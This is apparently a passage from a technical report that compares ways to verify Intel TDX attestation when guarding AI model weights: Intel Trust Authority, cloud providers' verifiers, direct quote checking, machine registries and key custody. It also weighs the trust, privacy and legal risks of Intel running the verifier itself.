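Bronk and colleagues let the issuer of a POE set its lifetime. They recommend short periods, with renewal at each TCB recovery, but Intel's software for creating POEs defaults to five years. The format has no built-in revocation, so if a cloud company sold a server after two years, the old POE could still appear valid for another three. A relying party should find out how the issuer withdraws POEs before relying on them.

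Sakurai, who works for the Japanese company Acompany, proposes a similar scheme that also covers AMD and Arm processors. An organisation issues an ordinary X.509 certificate for each of its machines and can revoke it without waiting for the chip maker. In Sakurai's tests the extra check added about 5 milliseconds to the verification of a TDX quote. Other designs aim to establish more than an owner's word, at a higher cost:

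| Scheme | Who vouches for the machine | Main drawback, according to Sakurai |
|---|---|---|
| POE | The owner or another issuer | Covers only Intel's SGX and TDX |
| TEE Anchor | The organisation that manages the machine | Depends on that organisation's physical security |
| Data Center Execution Assurance (DCEA) | The cloud company, through a TPM | Adds the TPM's own weaknesses and takes 300 to 550 milliseconds per TPM quote |
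| Proof of Cloud Alliance | Several organisations, in a shared registry | Needs measures such as physical witnessing, and a majority vote to add a machine |

*Mind the Gap*, a post on Flashbots's forum, describes DCEA as combining two roots of trust, one from the chip maker and one from the data centre's operator. That description fits all these schemes, and their reliance on the operator limits what they can prevent. They can stop an outsider from passing off a machine in a basement as one of Microsoft's, but they can't stop Microsoft from attaching an interposer to a server that really is on its list. Sakurai explicitly excludes attackers with physical access to the organisation's own machines. Only the Alliance involves outside witnesses, and they would presumably have to keep coming back to notice a device installed after their visit.

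A list also doesn't protect against a key that was stolen before the machine was added. In *How to recover trust in Intel TDX platform*, a post on Intel's forum, a user called Elod pointed out that a thief could extract the PCK months or years before a second-hand processor reaches its next owner. Elod asked how to make such a processor trustworthy again and how long that would take. The question had no reply in November 2025. Sakurai suggests that organisations use Intel's SGX Factory Reset to reset a machine's keys when they install it. But a reset doesn't revoke the old certificate. If the ID on the list stays the same, a quote forged with the old key would still match it, so a cautious buyer would also need Intel to revoke that certificate.

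## Does it matter that Intel makes the chip and runs the verifier?

Intel could get a fake TDX machine past any verifier, because every verifier depends on Intel's certificates. Running the verifier therefore gives Intel little new power to forge. But it gives Intel a record of its customers' attestations and a way to refuse a particular customer, and it creates an online service that others might attack.

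### The case that little is lost

A company that puts its model's weights in a TD already depends on Intel for most of the protection. Intel designed the processor that encrypts the TD's memory, wrote the TDX module, holds the key behind the root certificate, and decides which patch levels count as current. A dishonest Intel could expose the weights no matter who checked the quote. For example, it could certify a key that doesn't belong to any processor and use it to sign a quote for a TD that doesn't exist. Both Microsoft's verifier and the company's own DCAP software would accept that quote.

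Choosing a verifier with no ties to Intel would add a company to trust without removing one. If a small security firm ran the service, the model's owner would have to trust that firm's staff, code and signing key as well as Intel's chips. With Intel Trust Authority, the owner relies on Intel for both the chips and the verifier. SCRT Labs describes Intel as a third party with no operational stake in SCRT Labs' platform. That is true, but Intel does have a stake in the reputation of its chips.

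The argument works well against the worry that Intel as a whole might be dishonest, but less well against theft and mistakes, because a company trusted to make a processor may not keep all its systems equally safe. The key behind a root certificate signs very few things and can stay offline most of the time. The token-signing key, however, has to be available to a service that answers requests around the clock on machines rented from other companies. A thief could steal the token key without access to the root key.

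Outsiders have also examined the two systems to different degrees. Google (2023) spent nine months reviewing TDX with help from Intel's engineers, considered 81 potential attack vectors, and confirmed ten security issues. Its report is public, but the outside experts who read Trust Authority's code before its launch have apparently published nothing.

### What only a verifier can do

Some of the powers that worry critics of vendor-run verification come from making the chip, and others come from running the verifier. The table lists the two groups separately.

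| Power | As endorser | As verifier, in addition |
|---|---|---|
| Approve a false machine | Certify a false key, then sign a quote with it | Sign a false token without any quote |
| Refuse service | Revoke a machine's certificate, or stop supplying data | Refuse one customer or one request |
| Treat customers differently | Difficult, because most of the data is open to anyone and customers can compare copies | Easier, because each request carries a customer's access key |
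| Keep records | Which platforms received certificates | Which software ran on which machine, when, and for which customer |
| Grade Intel's own flaws | Set the patch status and list the advisories | Decide how soon to apply them |

The first row omits a difference in evidence. To deceive a relying party that checks quotes itself, Intel would have to hand over a signed quote and a certificate, which the relying party could keep and show to others. In the passport pattern, a relying party that uses Intel Trust Authority sees only the token, so it would have much less to investigate if the token were false.

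#### A record of who attests what

Intel keeps at least some of the tokens it issues. Customers have been able to decode historical tokens in its portal since November 2023, according to the service's release notes, *What's new* (2025). Intel's *Reports and metrics* (2024) describes summaries of each subscription's tokens and access-key usage, with response times. Intel's *Partner analytics* describes a page where resellers can see the number of attestations, the success rate and any failures, and filter most of the reports by customer.

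A token contains the TD's measurements and what appears to be an ID for the physical machine. From a series of tokens, Intel could work out roughly how many TDs a customer starts, how often they move between machines, and when the customer changes its software. Intel couldn't read the model or the prompts unless the application put them in the token. Still, a company that keeps its release schedule secret might not want its chip supplier to know this, especially if the supplier also sells to its competitors.

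Intel sees much less as endorser than as verifier. Johnson, Makaram and colleagues (2021) explain in *Supporting Intel® SGX on Multi-Package Platforms* that most cloud companies download certificates from Intel in bulk and cache them locally, so their servers can produce quotes "without any runtime communication with Intel". All four authors work for Intel, so this is the company's own account. Caching keeps Intel out of everyday attestation, but Intel is involved again when a customer uses Intel Trust Authority.

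Under the service agreement of June 2025, Intel owns the "usage data" it collects about how customers use the service. It may use this data however it likes, as long as it doesn't reveal to a third party that the data belongs specifically to one customer. Customers own the "content" they upload. The agreement doesn't make clear whether a stored token is usage data or content, so a customer with sensitive workloads should ask Intel.

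#### Refusing a customer

Intel can end the service agreement for any reason or none by giving written notice, and can change its terms without notice. The agreement also bars customers from uploading content directly related to military, defence or aerospace uses, or in support of law enforcement or national security. A defence contractor with a working TDX machine could therefore have no right to use Intel's verifier on it.

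Intel can also refuse people in its role as endorser. Its terms for the PCS and related services (Intel, 2023) let it end a user's access at any time "in Intel's sole discretion". But this power is harder to use against a single relying party. According to Intel's orientation guide to DCAP, only requests for PCK certificates need an account, so anyone can fetch the revocation lists and patch-level data. Intel currently sets this data to expire 30 days after download, so a relying party that lost access to the PCS would have up to a month to find a solution. A relying party that lost access to Intel Trust Authority would stop getting tokens immediately.

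*SRAS* (2024), a proposal for attestation among several parties that do not trust one another, criticises Intel Trust Authority as a centralised service that might be unavailable in some areas because of policy restrictions. Intel does exclude customers in the People's Republic of China.

#### Legal orders

Intel is an American company, and its service agreement is subject to Delaware law and US export controls. The agreement lets Intel suspend a customer's access to comply with local law. For transfers of European personal data, the customer acknowledges that Intel has considered how likely it is to receive government requests for information and that no extra safeguards are necessary, but the agreement includes no estimate of that likelihood.

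A government demand for stored tokens would be a fairly ordinary legal request. An order to sign a false token, so that an agency could obtain a model's decryption key, would be extraordinary, and no such case seems to be public. An order to certify a false processor would be just as extraordinary, and a government could already give Intel that order because Intel is the chip's endorser. The realistic added risk of Intel running the verifier is therefore that a government could obtain records or make Intel cut off a customer.

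#### Grading its own flaws

Intel has a commercial interest in playing down flaws in its processors. An OutOfDate status inconveniences cloud companies that buy many of them, and an alarming advisory may help a competitor. But Intel assigns that status as endorser, so every verifier that uses Intel's data inherits it. The verifier's main choice is when to enforce new data, and Intel Trust Authority does so sooner than DCAP's default, which normally waits a year. In this respect, the evidence counts against the suspicion that Intel's verifier is lenient toward Intel.

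The conflict of interest is more serious for weaknesses that Intel declines to treat as flaws. A machine vulnerable to a memory interposer can still have the status UpToDate, because Intel considers physical attacks outside its threat model. A verifier independent of Intel could add its own warning about such machines, or refuse to approve them outside known data centres. Intel would find it awkward to issue tokens that contradicted its own security statements.

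A customer harmed by a wrong verdict would probably get little compensation. Intel provides the service "as is", excludes liability for lost data and lost business, and caps most other claims at $25,000 in total. The PCS terms are stricter, with a cap of $100 or whatever the user paid over the previous six months. The service agreement also prohibits customers from publishing benchmarks or comparisons of the service without Intel's consent, which may discourage outside testing that would reveal wrong verdicts.

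### A comparison of the two routes

In April 2025, as part of a study of Google Cloud machines with H100 GPUs, CENSUS collected TDX quotes with Google's open-source library go-tdx-guest. It verified them both through Intel Trust Authority and directly against Intel's PCS data.

For the hosted route, the researchers sent the quote to Intel's European address and received a token. They still had to verify the token's signature, check the nonce, and interpret the patch status and policy results. For the direct route, they had to download Intel's data from the PCS and check the signatures, revocation lists and measurements themselves.

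CENSUS concludes that the hosted route is simpler but introduces "an additional trust anchor, the attestation service itself". The direct route takes more effort but keeps the service out of the trusted computing base, and CENSUS suggests it for organisations that want tighter control over trust decisions or have regulatory constraints.

The researchers also found a bug while testing Intel Trust Authority and reported it to Intel. They call it non-malicious but give no details, so readers can't judge how serious it was. They cite it as a reason for relying parties to compare each token with the original quote. Otherwise, they argue, the attestation service replaces the hardware as the root of trust.

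This is sound advice, but it removes much of the reason for using the service. In the passport pattern, the relying party doesn't normally have the quote, so the attester would have to send it along with the token. Comparing the token with the quote also catches only copying errors. If the service accepted a quote with an invalid signature, every field in the token could match the quote and still be false. To catch that, the relying party has to verify the quote's signature and certificate chain, which is most of the work of the direct route.

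### Does Intel hold the machines' private keys?

CENSUS claims that Intel can derive the private half of the PCK, the key that certifies a machine's quotes, and could therefore re-sign a tampered quote without breaking the certificate chain. It considers this unlikely but gives it as an example of how much signing power Intel has.

Each processor leaves the factory with two secrets in its fuses, a Provisioning Root Key and a Sealing Root Key. Johnson and colleagues at Intel write that the company stores a copy of the Provisioning Root Key and uses it to derive the processor's Provisioning Certification Key (PCK) and issue a certificate for it. heise online's *Intel encryption technology SGX* reports that, according to older documentation, Intel kept its copies of the provisioning keys in a hardware security module in a protected data centre and did not keep the sealing keys.

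Intel and the machine can both produce the private half of the PCK, which CENSUS wrongly describes as accessible only to Intel. Intel defines the PCK as a signing key available to the provisioning certification enclave on the machine. The machine needs this key to certify its own quoting enclave, and the PCS supplies only the certificate.

For servers with several processors, Intel derives the PCK from the platform keys. Intel says it keeps these keys only if the owner registered the machine directly. The choice is permanent for those keys, but the owner can reset the machine and start again with new ones.

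A relying party that has the quote can check the CachedKeys flag in the PCK certificate to see which method the owner chose. Intel's sample token has no corresponding claim, so the relying party can learn this only by verifying the quote directly. Intel sets the flag, so it doesn't protect against a dishonest Intel. But if Intel really has discarded the keys, nobody can later steal them from Intel or obtain them with a court order.

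A machine's PCK would let Intel impersonate the machine but not read everything on it. CENSUS explains that the quoting enclave derives its own signing key from the sealing secret, which Intel doesn't have. Intel could instead create a new signing key and certify it with the PCK, much as the TEE.fail researchers did with a stolen PCK. Data that an enclave has encrypted for storage is safer because, according to Intel, the platform keys alone are not enough to decrypt it.

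Intel's copy of the keys would be more useful to a thief than to Intel, because Intel runs the certificate authority and could certify a fake machine without using any real machine's key. Intel could put a real machine's ID in the new certificate to get past a registry such as Google's, though two certificates with the same ID and patch level but different keys would be evidence against Intel. A thief who stole the stored keys but not the authority's signing key could impersonate many real machines at once, whereas the interposer attacks yield the keys of one server at a time.

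### Can outsiders rebuild the TDX module?

A relying party that checks quotes itself needs to know the right value for every measurement, including MRSEAM, the measurement of the TDX module. If Intel supplies the value and nobody can check it, the relying party still has to trust Intel, even though it doesn't use Intel's verifier.

CENSUS rebuilt Intel's TD quoting enclave from the public source code and got the same MRENCLAVE as the version Intel ships with DCAP 1.19. But it reported that Intel offered no official documentation or tools for doing the same with the TDX module, and concluded that relying parties had to treat MRSEAM as a "black-box value".

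That conclusion was probably out of date when CENSUS published it. An Intel download page lists the module's source code "including instructions for reproducible build" for version 1.0 in August 2022, version 1.0.3 in February 2023 and a beta of version 1.5 in November 2023. For releases from 1.5 onwards, Intel directs developers to GitHub, where its *tdx-module* repository lists reproducing the official binary as one of the project's aims and provides signed copies for comparison. The instructions can differ between releases, so the builder has to use those for the version in the quote.

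CENSUS doesn't mention trying these instructions, so its report isn't evidence that they fail. The instructions alone don't prove that they work, but someone outside Intel could show that they do by publishing a rebuild whose hash matches MRSEAM in a live quote.

If the instructions do work, they weaken the argument that using Intel as both chipmaker and verifier requires no extra trust. Anyone could inspect the module's source, build it and compare the result with the quote. Nobody outside Intel can do this for the microservices that issue tokens, because Intel has apparently not published their source. The relying party could then check some of what it trusts Intel to do as chipmaker, but very little of what it trusts Intel to do as verifier.

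### Intel's earlier case for other verifiers

Intel itself once argued against relying on a central verifier. When it introduced DCAP, its central service for SGX checked every quote that used the older EPID signatures. Intel let others build verifiers partly because this service didn't suit networks without internet access or applications that shouldn't depend on a single verifier. In its orientation guide to DCAP, Intel adds that some organisations are "risk-averse in outsourcing trust decisions to third parties", and that some environments have requirements that conflict with EPID's privacy features.

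Intel Trust Authority brings back the central service and has most of these limitations. DCAP is still available and nobody has to use the hosted service, so Intel hasn't contradicted itself. But Rao described the service at its launch as "objective, third-party verification", which Intel had earlier said some customers would be reluctant to accept.

Academic critics of the first service went further. *A Survey on Hardware Approaches for Remote Attestation in Network Infrastructures* (2020) describes SGX attestation as a closed ecosystem that Intel totally controls. It notes that third parties can build their own attestation services but still need Intel's provisioning certification enclave, which acts as a local certificate authority on each machine.

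OPERA was designed in 2019 to replace Intel's central service with an open one. According to the literature review *Remote Attestation* (2021), it was meant to improve the openness, privacy and performance of the Intel-centred model. As *MAGE* (2020) describes it, an issuing enclave gives EPID signing keys to attestation enclaves on other machines, which then attest the enclaves running alongside them. Ordinary applications therefore don't have to contact Intel for each attestation.

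OPERA's code was completely open, so users could check what the enclaves did and did not have to trust the developer who had signed them. This provides stronger independence than changing the operator, because users place their trust in code that anyone can read.

OPERA's design had two limits. First, its issuing and attestation enclaves had no good way to recognise each other by their exact code, because each would have needed to contain the other's hash. *MAGE* reports that OPERA's designers left part of the checking to users instead. Second, OPERA still had to trust Intel as the endorser that identifies genuine SGX machines, because Intel controls their root secrets. This second limit applies to every alternative to Intel's verifier.

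### Which verifier protects against whom?

The right verifier depends on which threats worry the model's owner. The next table compares Intel Trust Authority with the cloud company's own verifier and with a key server that checks quotes itself, assuming the key server also compares the measurements with good reference values. The table lists two cases for an Intel insider because the answers differ.

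| Adversary | Cloud's own verifier | Intel Trust Authority | Relying party checks the quote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Host that lies about its machine | No protection, because the host can sign a false verdict | Protects | Protects |
| Host with physical access and a stolen PCK | No protection | No protection | No protection |
| Intel insider who controls the verifier | Not exposed | Exposed | Not exposed |
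| Intel insider who controls the certificate authority | Exposed | Exposed | Exposed |
| Legal order to Intel | Exposed only through Intel's role as endorser, though the cloud company may receive orders of its own | Also exposes stored tokens and access to the service | Exposed only through Intel's role as endorser |
| Thief with a stolen token key | Exposed if the key is the cloud company's | Exposed if the key is Intel's | No token key to steal |
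| NVIDIA approves a bad GPU | No protection | No protection | No protection |

In the first row, Intel Trust Authority clearly does better than the cloud's verifier. Intel designed it for this case, which is probably the one most customers have in mind. In the second row, all three verifiers receive a valid quote, but a key server that does its own quote checking can also look up the machine in a registry such as Google's.

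Direct verification is at least as good as Intel's service in every row of the table, so it is the better choice on trust alone. But the table leaves out the relying party's own mistakes. A company that writes its own verifier can forget to check the debug flag or use an old revocation list, as the sample tool in the TEE.fail case did. It also has to refresh Intel's data every month and request the early patch data if it wants results as strict as Intel's. On Azure it also has to follow the chain through the virtual TPM, and GPUs need a separate check that relies on NVIDIA's reference values.

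Some of this work is easier than it sounds because Intel's quote verification library is open source and runs on machines without SGX or TDX, so a key server in the owner's office can use it. On a machine with SGX, the library can also produce a report showing that the result came from Intel's verification enclave. One part of a company could then verify quotes for the others without their having to trust its server completely.

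A company that guards a very valuable model and has security engineers should probably check quotes itself. The extra work is modest compared with the value of the weights, and it removes the risk that someone steals a token-signing key and uses it against the company. For a small team whose main worry is the cloud provider, Intel's service is likely to be safer than a hastily written verifier. Customers who trust their cloud provider and fear only an intruder on the machine gain less from either option.

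### When do two verifiers help?

A key server can refuse to release the model's key unless two verifiers approve the machine. This helps when the two could fail for different reasons. If the server requires tokens from both Microsoft's verifier and Intel's, a dishonest administrator at either company can't get the model's key with a false token, and a thief who has stolen only one of the signing keys can't either.

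The key server should require both tokens to contain the same public key, to make sure they are about the same TD. Otherwise, a corrupt verifier could issue a token containing an attacker's public key, and the attacker could obtain an honest token from a different, genuine TD. The server would then have two valid tokens and might encrypt the model's key for the attacker.

A second verifier doesn't help against a host with a stolen PCK or against a corrupt insider at Intel's certificate authority, because both verifiers rely on the same root certificate. A second check helps against a stolen key only if it uses different evidence, such as a registry of machines in guarded data centres. For GPUs, a second verifier that also consults NVIDIA's service would just repeat NVIDIA's result.

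Requiring both approvals also makes interruptions more likely. If each service were available 99.95% of the time and their failures never overlapped, one of them would be unavailable to the key server for almost nine hours a year. The verifiers may also return different results for an uncompromised machine, because one enforces new patch data immediately and the other does so later. An owner could avoid these interruptions by accepting either token, but an attacker would then only have to corrupt the weaker verifier.

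A company that can manage it can reasonably combine direct verification with Intel Trust Authority. The company's own check protects it from a false token, and Intel's catches mistakes in the company's code and patch data. Intel's verifier is not fully separate from Microsoft's, because Azure is one of the clouds that host Intel's service.
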